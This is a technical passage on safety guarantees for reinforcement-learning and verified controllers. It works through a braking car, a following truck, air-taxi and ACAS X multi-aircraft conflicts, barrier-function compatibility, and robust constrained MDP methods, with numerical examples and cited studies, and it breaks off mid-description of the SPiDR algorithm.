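Even where the lemma applies, a small model error can push a policy over its cost budget. In an example by As and colleagues, an agent chooses one action and then stays forever in one of two states. One state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives neither. With their error parameter set to 0.01, the riskier action leads to the costly state with probability 0.51 in every simulator but 0.52 in reality. The budget is 50.49, which is exactly the simulated cost of that action with γ = 0.99. Training selects the riskier action because it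 earns more reward, and the real cost is 51.48. The excess is only 2 per cent, but a policy that uses its whole budget in simulation will exceed it in reality if the simulators underestimate its cost at all.

### Failure probability over a finite run

Some requirements limit the chance of failure during a run of fixed length. Suppose a controller has a designed risk of 0.0001 over 1,000 steps, and each real step departs from the model with probability at most 0.00001. The probability that a whole run follows the model is at least (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99005. In the worst case, where every departure causes a failure, the total risk is at most 0.0001 + 0.00995, or about 0.01, which is a hundred times the designed risk.

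*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) cites Bian and Abate's general result that if two models nearly agree at each step, their probabilities for any property of a finite run differ by a bounded amount. In a related theorem in *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021), the allowance for error grows linearly with the number of steps, as in the car calculation, where each of the first thousand steps adds about 0.00001.

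A run without a fixed end has no such limit. If a failure state is unreachable in the model but the real system has any constant positive probability of reaching it at each step, the system is certain to fail eventually. With a probability of 0.00001 per step, the chance of failure reaches 63 per cent after 100,000 steps, which take less than three hours at ten steps per second.

To keep the total below 0.0002, the departure probability must be no more than about one in ten million per step. If n independent steps pass without a departure, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on that probability is roughly 3/n. To show that the probability is this low, the engineers would need 30 million steps without a departure, or about 830 hours at ten steps per second. Those steps would have to be collected under the conditions of later use, and the departures would have to be events that the model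 rules out, because otherwise nobody could recognize one.

### A hard guarantee on a slippery road

The braking car's safety filter applies full braking 30 m from the obstacle, assuming a deceleration of 8 m/s². If the road allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m to stop. After 30 m of braking its speed is √(20² − 2 × 4 × 30) = √160, so the car hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s (46 km/h).

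| Available deceleration | Distance needed from 20 m/s | Result of braking at 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | Stops 5 m short |
| 6.67 m/s² | 30 m | Stops at the obstacle |
| 6.5 m/s² | 30.8 m | Impact at 3.2 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | Impact at 6.3 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | Impact at 10 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | Impact at 12.6 m/s |

The guarantee holds as long as the actual deceleration is at least five-sixths of the assumed value. Below that threshold, the impact speed rises steeply. A deceleration only 2.5 per cent below the threshold causes an impact at 3.2 m/s.

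A machine-checked proof for this car would still be valid on the slippery road, but it would imply nothing about what the car will do, because its premise of 8 m/s² braking would be false. With B = 4 m/s², the same proof would require the filter to act at 50 m or earlier.

### What a conditional guarantee is worth

Critics can fairly object that such a guarantee is worthless because it assumes what is in doubt. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) says that choosing an uncertainty set in advance has the same problem, because the choice implicitly assumes knowledge of how the environment will change. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) write that designers seldom know the safety-relevant dynamics, and find that shields built on single best estimates of the transition probabilities can violate their safety limits.

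A proof is still useful because it replaces a vague question with specific ones that engineers can measure. No test can directly show whether a car will ever hit an obstacle, but the proof reduces that question to others, such as whether the brakes deliver at least 6.67 m/s², whether they act without delay and whether the distance reading is correct. Fulton and Platzer take this view when they call a proof in a single well-modelled environment necessary but not sufficient. Their theorem prover can also generate checks that test at run time whether the observed motion agrees with the equations.

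Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use sampled transitions to build a set of models that contains the true one with a stated confidence. Their shield is safe for every model in the set, so the user no longer has to know the exact probabilities. The user must trust, however, that the samples came from the environment in which the system will run.

In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to switch among 81 feedback controllers for a quadcopter. They proved that the quadcopter's tracking errors stay within set bounds however the policy switches. The proof assumes that the aircraft matches the model exactly and that its actuators never reach their limits, and it doesn't cover delay.

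Tsai and colleagues then broke these assumptions in simulation, counting a run as safe if the aircraft avoided extreme tilt, low altitude and large sideways excursions. With a sensing delay of 60 milliseconds, the policy with certified controllers was safe in all 200 runs, while a policy with uncertified controllers was safe in 2 per cent. At 100 milliseconds, no policy stayed safe. They state that these tests do not extend the certificate. The uncertified controllers also covered a wider range of settings, and the more extreme settings may explain the difference at 60 milliseconds. Still, listing the premises made it clear that delay should be tested, and the results give anyone deploying this drone a reason to measure it.

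The objection still holds where a premise is hard to check or the designers left something out. For example, a driver can't measure the grip of the next stretch of road by braking gently on this one. A proof can also have true premises but use a definition of safety that omits a harm, such as a rear-end collision. A conditional guarantee is therefore useful evidence when the engineers can show that its premises hold and that its definition of safety covers the harms that matter, but it is misleading when quoted without its premises.

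### Guarantees with a built-in tolerance

Designers can make a hard guarantee weaken gradually by proving in advance how far a disturbance can push the system. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) develops this idea using a function h that is negative outside the safe set. The controller keeps the system inside a larger set, where h may fall below zero. In *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021), this set must grow with the largest disturbance and equal the original safe set when the disturbance is zero.

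*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) calculates the lowest value h can reach. In its pendulum example with a constant tuning setting, this value is proportional to the square of the disturbance, so doubling the disturbance lets the system go four times as far past the boundary. If the calculation gives h = −2 m for a car, its designers can add 2 m to the required gap. They still need to know the largest disturbance, and the brakes must have enough spare power to counteract it.

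In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) build tolerance for model error into a learned safety filter. They train a neural network to score each state by how close the system could come to failure within a fixed time, under the best control and the worst disturbance. The filter takes over when the score is zero or less. A safe score must satisfy an inequality with a term that depends on the modelled dynamics, and the training aims to satisfy it with a margin ε. They prove that if the margin holds everywhere and the real dynamics change that term by no more than ε, the filter still marks every truly unsafe state as unsafe.

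They tested the filter on two simulated aircraft, making the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the model assumed. Each version's collision rate stayed roughly constant until the fractional change in speed reached about ε, and then rose. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to ε, because a larger margin also marks more safe states as unsafe. The theorem doesn't fully cover the trained networks, because they violated the required inequalities at 1 to 3 per cent of sampled points.

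### How much deviation a given controller tolerates

When a worst-case bound is too loose, engineers can ask how much the environment would have to change before a particular controller failed. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) define a controller's tolerance as the largest set of parameter changes under which it always meets its safety requirement. If only the brakes vary, the braking car's tolerance is every deceleration of 6.67 m/s² or more. For a neural network in a complex simulator, the exact set is intractable to compute, so the researchers search for the smallest change that causes a violation.

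They applied the search to six simulated systems. The smallest harmful change they found had a normalized size of 0.020 for a lunar lander, 0.068 for a car driving in a circle, 0.156 for a car driving between two boundaries and 0.256 for a cart balancing a pole. For the car with two boundaries, weakening both the steering and speed commands by 17 to 18 per cent is a change of size 0.190. That change caused no violation in their search, although a smaller one in a different direction did. A single percentage therefore can't describe the tolerance when several parameters vary. The search also gives only an upper limit on the tolerance, since it may have missed a smaller harmful change.

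Verification can give a lower limit on how much model error a controller tolerates. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) considers a pendulum whose motor command differs from the intended one by up to a fraction α. Successful verification proves that the controller stabilizes the pendulum for every motor strength between 1 − α and 1 + α times the nominal value. The true tolerance lies between the largest α that passes verification and the smallest deviation known to cause failure. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) trains the policy to widen the range of scenarios in which it is safe, with statistical guarantees instead of a proof.

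Tolerance also depends on the direction of the error and on the available margin. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a safety filter on a pendulum with a margin of 1.9 degrees. The filter acted on about 30 per cent of steps when the real mass was 0.7 times the modelled mass, but on only 5 per cent when it was 1.3 times. The lighter pendulum swings faster than the model predicts. For a quadrotor with a 9-degree margin, the filter acted on at most 0.2 per cent of steps in either case.

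## Checking what happens when two hazards occur together

Engineers usually compute a safe set for one hazard at a time, because a single-hazard model is smaller and easier to verify. A controller that passes the check for each hazard alone can still have no safe action when two hazards are present. Each separate safe set contains the states from which some sequence of actions avoids one hazard. A state can therefore belong to both sets even if every sequence that avoids one hazard leads into the other. The joint safe set contains only the states from which a single sequence avoids both hazards, so it can be smaller than the intersection of the separate sets.

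### An obstacle ahead and a truck behind

The braking car is travelling at 20 m/s with a stationary obstacle 45 m ahead. A truck follows 10 m behind at the same speed. Its driver reacts 1 second after the car starts to brake, and the truck then slows at 3 m/s². Neither vehicle can change lanes.

The car could avoid either hazard alone. Full braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in 25 m, 20 m short of the obstacle. If there were no obstacle, the car could hold its speed and the truck would never reach it. The state is therefore in the separate safe set for each hazard.

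To stop within 45 m, the car must brake at 20²/(2 × 45) = 4.4 m/s² or more. The truck travels 20 m while its driver reacts and another 20²/(2 × 3) = 66.7 m while it brakes. It starts 10 m behind the car, so it stops 76.7 m beyond the car's present position. To stay ahead of the truck, the car must take at least 76.7 m to stop, so it can brake at no more than 20²/(2 × 76.7) = 2.6 m/s², and no braking rate satisfies both limits.

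Varying the braking rate during the stop doesn't help. Even if the car starts braking at once, the truck can't stop until 31.7 m past the obstacle, and the car is between the truck and that point. The table shows what happens first at four constant braking rates.

| Car's braking rate | First collision | Closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 m/s² | With the obstacle | 12.9 m/s |
| 3.5 m/s² | With the truck, 0.2 m before the obstacle | 4.5 m/s |
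| 4.4 m/s² | With the truck, after 2.4 seconds | 6.5 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | With the truck, after 1.6 seconds | 11.1 m/s |

The car's safety filter produces the last of these outcomes when it brakes fully 30 m from the obstacle, as its designers verified.

For this example, engineers can write down the joint safe set. Let D be the distance to the obstacle and G the gap to the truck. At 20 m/s, with the truck at least 10 m behind, the car can avoid both hazards if D is at least 25 m and D + G is at least 86.7 m, the truck's total stopping distance. The separate checks require only the first condition. Here D + G is 55 m, so the second condition is not met.

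### The conflict as two barrier constraints

With control barrier functions, a conflict between hazards appears as two limits that no action can satisfy. Let u be the car's braking rate, v its speed, w the truck's speed and ρ the truck driver's remaining reaction time. Two suitable functions are

h₁ = D − v²/(2 × 4.44)

h₂ = G + v²/(2 × 2.61) − wρ − w²/(2 × 3).

h₁ is the distance left to the obstacle if the car brakes at 4.44 m/s². h₂ is the gap left between the vehicles after both have stopped, if the car brakes at 2.61 m/s². Both are zero in the example, so neither may fall. Once the car starts to brake, their rates of change are

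dh₁/dt = v(u/4.44 − 1) and dh₂/dt = v(1 − u/2.61).

The obstacle therefore requires u ≥ 4.44 and the truck requires u ≤ 2.61.

Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, call a set of constraints compatible in a state if one action satisfies them all. They use a general test for constraints of the form c + d·u ≥ 0, where u is the action. The constraints are incompatible if some non-negative weights make the u terms cancel and the weighted constants add up to less than zero. For the car, the constraints are u − 4.44 ≥ 0 and 2.61 − u ≥ 0. Adding them with equal weights cancels u and gives −1.83 ≥ 0, which is false, so no action satisfies both.

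Cohen and colleagues also prove that constraints are always compatible when a system must keep several outputs between fixed lower and upper bounds and its controls can steer each output independently. A car between two stationary walls is a simple case. However, the proof assumes unlimited control inputs, and it does not cover the truck, which acts as a wall that moves forward until it has passed the obstacle.

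### How far the brakes could help

When a safety filter can't find an action, its optimizer normally reports only that the problem is infeasible. In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, Sah and Keshavan (2026) instead compute a number, the feasibility reserve. They combine the constraints into a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1, and subtract what this sum requires from the most that the actuators can supply in its direction. The reserve is the smallest such difference over all weightings, and some action satisfies every constraint if and only if the reserve is zero or more.

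For the car, the lowest value occurs when the weights are equal. The demand is (4.44 − 2.61)/2 = 0.92 m/s², and the supply is zero because braking harder helps with one constraint exactly as much as it hurts with the other. The reserve is therefore −0.92 m/s², and the best compromise, braking at about 3.5 m/s², misses each limit by 0.92 m/s². Stronger brakes would not change the reserve. Sah and Keshavan prove this for any state where the weighted constraints cancel in every direction the actuators can push.

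Passing their test at one instant doesn't guarantee that a feasible action will exist later. Suppose the car's designers use the earlier barrier function h = D − v²/16, which assumes full braking at 8 m/s², with the rule dh/dt ≥ −h. At 45 m, h is 20 m and the filter requires no braking. Any braking rate up to 2.61 m/s² then satisfies both constraints, so the test finds no conflict, although a collision is already unavoidable. If the car brakes at 2.61 m/s², the constraints become incompatible about 0.6 seconds later, with the obstacle 34 m away. Engineers therefore have to run the test along predicted trajectories as well as in the current state.

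### Three vehicles and the leaky corner

The same problem arises when every vehicle is trying to avoid the others. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025), Choi, Aloor and colleagues simulate an air taxi flying at 110 knots towards two others between 1.3 and 1.4 km away. The taxis cannot stop in the air and accelerate only weakly, so they mostly avoid each other by turning. The safety filters prevent a collision between two taxis, but three taxis come closer than the required distance, even though every pair starts inside its own safe set and all three try to keep apart. Researchers call the region inside the separate safe sets but outside the joint one a "leaky corner". Choi and colleagues say that how to find these regions without recomputing the whole joint problem is an open question.

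Safety can be guaranteed for three vehicles under stricter starting conditions. *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* (Chen, Shih and Tomlin, 2016) uses the fact that a vehicle outside the danger region of one other vehicle can avoid it whatever that vehicle does. This isn't guaranteed for two vehicles at once, so an optimization program assigns each vehicle at most one other to avoid, and never assigns both members of a pair to avoid each other. If vehicle 1 can initially avoid vehicle 2, vehicle 2 can avoid vehicle 3, and vehicle 3 can avoid vehicle 1, the program maintains this cycle and no vehicle enters another's danger zone.

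The cycle works because three vehicles form three pairs, so each vehicle can take responsibility for one. Four vehicles form six pairs but can cover only four, leaving two uncovered, so Chen and colleagues give no hard guarantee for more than three vehicles. Their scheme also requires every vehicle to follow its assignment. In the truck example, the car would avoid the obstacle and the truck would avoid the car. If the car brakes fully, this would work only if the truck is at least 61.7 m behind.

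Choi and colleagues express a similar idea as a distance, the *conflict range*, beyond which a vehicle can avoid another even if the other behaves as badly as possible. For the air taxis it is 4,600 feet when the required separation is 2,200 feet. If a vehicle has at most one neighbour inside this range, and the two can still avoid each other by cooperating, the vehicle can avoid every other vehicle. This applies only to that vehicle, because two of its neighbours may still be in conflict with each other.

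They used the range to train a policy by reinforcement learning, penalising it when more than one other vehicle is inside the range and approaching. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations in which constraints might conflict. A safety filter then corrects its actions, considering only the most urgent neighbouring vehicle.

In simulations with four drones, this new method and two alternatives had almost no near-collisions, so four drones were too few to show a difference between them. With eight drones crossing between two lines, drones using the alternatives were too close together in about 9 per cent of the recorded data, while those using the new method had no near-collisions in 25 runs.

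The air-taxi results were weaker. When eight taxis merged into one corridor, near-collisions made up 0.055 per cent of the recorded data for a policy trained without the filter or the penalty, and 0.021 per cent with the method. When 16 taxis flew through two crossing corridors, the rate barely fell, from 0.058 to 0.056 per cent, although the average journey was a third shorter. The method makes conflicts less common in some traffic patterns, but it gives no guarantee once several vehicles are close together.

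### Why the tightest constraint is not enough

A filter that considers only the most urgent hazard is simple and has only one constraint to satisfy at a time. But when two hazards are almost equally urgent, correcting for one pushes the system towards the other, which then becomes the most urgent. The filter may switch back and forth between them until the system violates one of the constraints.

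*Exact-Safe MPPI* (Coker and Cui, 2026) compares a filter that enforces only the tightest constraint with one that enforces every constraint whose barrier value is close to the smallest. Coker and Cui paired each filter with a planner that simulates many random action sequences and favours those that score better. In a simulated map with nine constraints, they ran each filter 100 times towards each of four goals. Enforcing only the tightest constraint led to safety violations and more abrupt switching of the controls, though they don't report how many violations occurred. Enforcing all the nearly tight constraints led to no violations. Their safety theorem still assumes that some action satisfies all the enforced constraints at once, so this filter would fail in the truck example too.

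The most urgent hazard is often not the cause of a conflict. Sah and Keshavan examined 52 conflicts among 6 to 16 simulated vehicles that could accelerate only in the direction they faced. Relaxing the constraint that their method identified made a common action available in 94 per cent of cases. Relaxing the constraint between the closest pair of vehicles, or one chosen by a similar rule, did so in only 4 to 6 per cent.

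They also studied how vehicles should divide the work of keeping apart. With an equal split, a vehicle with several neighbours may be assigned more than it can do while another could do more. In 160 simulated tasks with vehicles of unequal strength, at least one vehicle had no permitted action in 51 per cent of control steps. An optimized split reduced this to 6.2 per cent, and runs with a safety violation fell from 118 to 24. Even a central filter, which chose all the actions together, found no solution in 5.6 per cent of steps, because some conflicts came from the vehicles' positions and speeds rather than from poor coordination.

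### How ACAS X combines several intruders

The ACAS X decision table covers only one intruder, so when there are several, the system has to combine a separate look-up for each. According to Katz and colleagues, it finds the lowest value of each advisory across the intruders and selects the advisory whose lowest value is highest. This max-min rule is a form of *utility fusion*.

Suppose that climbing scores −1 against one intruder and −9 against another, descending scores −8 and −2, and staying level scores −5 and −4. The system compares the lowest score for each action (−9, −8 and −5) and selects level flight because −5 is the highest of these. This rules out an advisory that works well against one intruder but is disastrous against the other. TCAS instead chooses an advisory for each intruder and applies hand-written rules when the advisories conflict.

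Fusing the tables with the max-min rule can overestimate safety even if each table is exactly right. The rule compares the immediate choices, but each stored value also assumes that the aircraft will afterwards do whatever is best against that one intruder, and these future plans may be incompatible. If the car used such a rule at 45 m, the obstacle table would rate coasting as safe because the car could still brake hard later, and the truck table would do so because the car need never brake. The rule would therefore permit coasting in a state from which a collision is certain.

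### Three aircraft in a stress test

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested a prototype of ACAS X in simulation, using an algorithm that searches for likely sequences of events leading to failure. In 100 searches with three aircraft, they found 25 near mid-air collisions, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots obeyed every advisory after a fixed delay of three or five seconds, so these failures did not require a faulty sensor or a pilot who ignored the system.

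In several of these encounters, the problem was coordination between aircraft. Collision avoidance units coordinate in pairs, so that the two aircraft receive opposite advisories. With three aircraft, the one in the middle may receive one message not to climb and another not to descend. It then normally stays level while the others pass above and below.

All three aircraft can receive conflicting messages if the pairwise decisions form a circle, where the first should pass above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. Each decision makes sense for its pair, but no order of altitudes satisfies all three. In the simulation, the system gave all three aircraft the same vertical rate. They followed it, so they gained no vertical separation and came too close after 38 seconds.

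Another encounter resembled the truck example. One aircraft had a second below it and a third descending from above, which left it little room to manoeuvre. Lee and colleagues were unsure whether any satisfactory solution existed. The two failures call for different remedies, since better messages could break a circle of decisions but can't give an aircraft more room.

The algorithm found 25 near-collisions in 100 searches by steering the simulated pilots' manoeuvres towards failure. The aircraft also started evenly spaced around a circle and flew towards its centre, so without intervention they would meet after about 40 seconds. The result therefore does not estimate how often three-aircraft encounters end in a near-collision.

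Lee and colleagues also found 18 near-collisions in 100 two-aircraft searches, but the difference between that figure and the 25 found with three aircraft doesn't measure how much danger the third aircraft adds. The two-aircraft encounters started from a statistical model based on radar data, and each search had 2,000 iterations instead of 1,000. The three-aircraft test does show that pairwise coordination could fail in the prototype, and how.

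Lee and colleagues call the circular conflict very rare but important and write that the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both addressing it, but they don't describe a change. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, after further development. Katz and colleagues' 2025 review still describes pairwise messages, in which one aircraft of each pair chooses first and tells the other which direction to avoid. ACAS X uses the same scheme as TCAS because the two systems will share the airspace for years. The review's description doesn't show whether the accepted version still has the fault, because a special rule for three aircraft could prevent it without replacing the pairwise scheme. Anyone relying on the system in dense traffic would need results from the same three-aircraft test on the current version.

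### Are joint hazards too rare to matter?

Designers can reply that a model should concentrate on common situations. This is reasonable for ACAS X because most encounters involve one intruder and air traffic control usually keeps other aircraft away. Lee and colleagues report that, in large sets of simulated encounters, a near mid-air collision was 17 to 54 per cent less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS. A larger model might have delayed that benefit or been impossible to compute.

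But the argument depends on the probability that the hazards coincide, which designers often calculate by assuming independence. If two hazards are each present 1 per cent of the time and are independent, they coincide 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that both occur only in rain, that it rains 5 per cent of the time, and that when it rains each hazard has a 20 per cent chance of being present, independently of the other. Each is still present 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 per cent of the time, but they coincide 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2 per cent of the time, 20 times as often as the first calculation gives.

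The factor of 20 is one divided by the probability of rain. In general, when two hazards occur only under a shared cause and are otherwise independent, the rarer the cause, the more the independence calculation underestimates how often they occur together. Statistics on each hazard separately can't reveal the error, because each hazard occurs 1 per cent of the time whether or not the two share a cause.

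Joint hazards can also account for most of the remaining risk even when they are rare, because the filter already handles single hazards. Suppose the filter fails in one of every 10,000 situations with a single hazard, but in every situation with both. Single hazards are present about 2 per cent of the time, so they contribute a risk of about 0.0002 per cent. Joint hazards contribute 0.01 per cent if the two hazards are independent, which is about 50 times as much, and 0.2 per cent if rain causes both, which is about 1,000 times as much.

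Engineers can test the independence assumption with recorded data. If the two hazards never coincide in 1,500 independent moments, sampled in all weathers, the 3/n limit rules out a joint frequency above 0.2 per cent. Ruling out a frequency above 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000 moments. The data must record the hazards together. Katz and colleagues describe aviation encounter models that use nine months of radar tracks. These models represent many dependencies, such as higher aircraft tending to fly faster, but they generate encounters between only two aircraft, so engineers need a separate estimate of how often three meet.

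Even a correct frequency can mislead if it ignores how the controller's own actions create hazards. The truck poses no danger until the car brakes for the obstacle. If the car seldom braked hard in past drives, the log would contain few dangerous encounters with trucks, even if trucks often followed closely. The relevant frequency is how often a truck is close behind when the filter would brake, including when braking is unnecessary.

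### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to model the hazards together. For the car, this adds three variables (the truck's gap, speed and remaining reaction time) and gives the simple rule for D + G. For aircraft, it takes much more computation. Choi and colleagues described a pair of air taxis with five variables and computed the pair's safe set in less than an hour. A third taxi adds its position, heading and speed, making nine variables. On a grid with 50 values per variable, the joint problem has 50⁴, or 6.25 million, times as many states. If the computation for two taxis took one hour, the computation for three would take about 700 years at the same number of states per hour.

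Some systems have a structure that avoids this growth. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) computes sets for smaller subsystems and combines them into a set for the full system, without adding approximation error in the cases its theory covers. Its results are stronger when the subsystems don't share a control. The car is a difficult case because the same brake pedal affects both hazards.

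The extra work of checking hazards together explains why designers still combine pairwise results. For example, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) trains barrier functions for a robot and one obstacle, then combines them to handle a varying number of moving obstacles. In simulations and hardware experiments, robots using this method avoided collisions better than robots using hand-designed methods. These results support the method in the tested scenarios but don't show that the combined constraints can always be satisfied at the same time.

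A compatibility check takes less work than a joint model because it needs only the constraints and the actuator limits. Designers can run it over many combinations of hazards before deployment to find the states where no action available to the filter would satisfy all the constraints. During operation, the check can warn of a conflict but can't resolve it, so its value depends on how early the warning comes. In the truck example, a check that uses only the current state gives its warning after a collision has become unavoidable.

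Larger margins can help the controller without requiring it to solve the joint problem exactly, but they have to apply to the right quantity. Moving the point of full braking from 30 m to 45 m adds 15 m of space in front of the obstacle, but the truck still hits the car at 11.1 m/s. Lower speed helps with both hazards. With the same distances, and both vehicles travelling at 15.4 m/s instead of 20 m/s, the car can brake at 2.6 m/s² and avoid both collisions, though a kilometre then takes 65 seconds instead of 50.

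Margins can also stop a robot from doing its job. One common way to merge several barriers replaces them with a smooth function that is always below the smallest. This adds a hidden margin, which is largest where several constraints are equally tight, such as the middle of a gap between two obstacles. Coker and Cui calculated when the extra margin would close a passable gap. In 1,050 simulated runs below their threshold, no robot got through and 99.6 per cent came to a standstill, although none violated a safety constraint. Reducing the smoothing reopens the gap, but very little smoothing caused numerical errors. The two settings with the least smoothing led to 34 and 53 violations in the nine-constraint map.

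Designers can instead limit where and when the system operates, so that the two hazards don't occur together. Aviation already does this. Choi and colleagues note that existing collision avoidance systems assume at most two aircraft per conflict, and that earlier traffic planning usually makes this true. Such limits reduce the number of aircraft the airspace can hold, and a conflict can still involve more than two aircraft if the planning fails.

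An operating limit could allow the car to drive at 20 m/s only when any truck behind it is at least 61.7 m away. The car could then brake fully for an obstacle without considering the truck, and the original one-hazard check would be sufficient. This distance depends on the truck driver reacting within 1 second and the truck braking at 3 m/s² or more. The car can't make the truck keep its distance, so it would have to slow down whenever a truck came closer, and it would need a rear sensor to detect this.

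## Training a policy for a range of possible environments

If designers don't know how much grip the road will have, they can train the car's policy on many possible roads instead of one. Methods for doing this differ mainly in how much weight they give to the worst roads. More weight on the worst roads usually makes the policy safer but slower on good ones.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization trains one policy in many simulated environments with randomly drawn physical parameters. The procedure has four steps.

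1. The designers choose which parameters to vary and over what range, such as a braking deceleration between 4 and 8 m/s².
2. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a value for every parameter.
3. The policy drives through the episode, usually without access to those values.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy to increase its average reward over all episodes.

In a constrained MDP, the average cost over all episodes must also stay within the budget. Training across a range of environments is popular because it requires few changes to an ordinary training program and the simulators can run in parallel. According to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a wider range covers larger model errors but makes learning harder and may make the policy more conservative.

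Training on a wider range of environments doesn't guarantee safety. In simulation, As and colleagues trained a race car with a throttle parameter between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in steps to between 0.1 and 0.9. With every range, the car exceeded its cost budget in the test simulator, which modelled tyre forces that the training simulators left out.

### How an average can hide a failure

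Suppose one training episode in ten takes place on a wet road, and the car crashes in every wet episode but never in a dry one. If a crash costs 1, the average cost is 0.1, so the policy meets a budget of 0.1. In a town where half of all drives are wet, its average cost would be 0.5. Halving the budget to 0.05 would still allow a crash in half of the wet training episodes.

One remedy is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10 per cent. In this example, the worst 10 per cent of episodes all end in a crash, so their average cost is 1. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) puts such a limit on an agent's speed, so that many slow moments can't offset a few very fast ones.

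CVaR over episodes is less informative when the cost is only 0 or 1. If fewer than 10 per cent of episodes end in a crash, CVaR is ten times the crash rate, whether the crashes happen on one type of road or on all of them. To expose the wet-road failure, designers can average the cost within each environment and then look at the worst 10 per cent of environments. The result is 1 for the policy that fails on wet roads, but 0.1 for a policy that crashes in a tenth of episodes on every road.

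Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea at every step. Their method, RAMU, starts from a probability distribution over transition models. When it estimates future cost and reward, it gives more weight to the models that predict higher cost or lower reward. Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to preparing for the worst case among a set of reweighted versions of that distribution. RAMU needs data from only one training environment, which helps when designers don't have a fast simulator with adjustable physics.

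### Planning for the worst model

A robust constrained MDP requires the policy to stay within budget in every model in an uncertainty set U:

maximize min over P in U of E_P[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to max over P in U of E_P[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

The policy that crashes on every wet road fails this test no matter how rare rain is, because its expected cost in the wet model is 1.

The worst model for reward can differ from the worst model for cost. Suppose the car starts braking fully 30 m from the obstacle, its deceleration could be anywhere from 4 to 8 m/s², and the reward depends only on how gently it brakes. Reward is lowest at 8 m/s², where the braking is harshest, but cost is highest at 4 m/s², where the car hits the obstacle.

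This difference makes the problem hard to solve. The usual penalty method trains on the combined reward r − λc, which works because total reward and total cost come from the same model. In the robust problem, the worst-case model for reward can differ from the one for cost, and either can change whenever the policy changes. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) notes that even with λ fixed, designers can't use robust value iteration, the standard dynamic programming method for worst-case problems.

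Gradual improvement can also get stuck. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two models, where a change of action would improve the objective in one but worsen the constraint in the other. The two effects cancel, so learning stops at a poor policy although a better one exists. The paper proposes an algorithm that follows either the objective or the constraint at each update, never their sum. However, an erratum states that the paper's main guarantee is incorrect and that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty in each state and action is independent of the rest. No known algorithm can therefore solve every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time.

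*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the penalty method can fail for every value of λ. In the paper's example, an agent earns a reward of 1 per step in its home state but must also visit a second state. Action a₁ takes it there with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst case for reward is 0.75, and the worst case for the visits is 0.25.

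Suppose γ is 0.5 and the discounted number of visits must be at least 0.1. According to Ma and colleagues' formulas, the best policy chooses a₁ about 42 per cent of the time and earns at least 1.73. For any λ, however, the penalized score is highest when the agent either never chooses a₁, which breaks the requirement, or always chooses it, which guarantees only 1.45. Their numerical example shows the same failure, but it requires 1 visit, and no policy can guarantee more than 0.22.

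Their alternative algorithm updates the policy to reduce the violation whenever a constraint is violated and to increase the reward otherwise, and it keeps the best acceptable policy found so far. This policy is close to the best one, up to an error that grows with the size of the uncertainty set. In a small grid world where the agent might slip, the algorithm learned a longer, safer path, while a method that ignored slipping learned the shortest one.

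*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) compares a worst-case method with RAMU. The worst-case method was safe in 87 per cent of test environments, so designing for the worst model in a set didn't make the policy safe everywhere. RAMU was safe in 80 per cent and earned slightly more reward.

### SPiDR: adding disagreement to the cost

SPiDR, an algorithm by As and colleagues, aims for similar caution without solving a worst-case problem. It keeps domain randomization but adds a penalty to the cost when simulators predict different outcomes for the same action.

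1. The algorithm draws parameters for a batch of simulators. For each one, it also draws an ensemble of n further simulators.
2. The policy chooses an action a in state s. The main simulator returns the next state, the reward and the cost c(s, a).
3. Each ensemble member predicts the next state from the same s and a.
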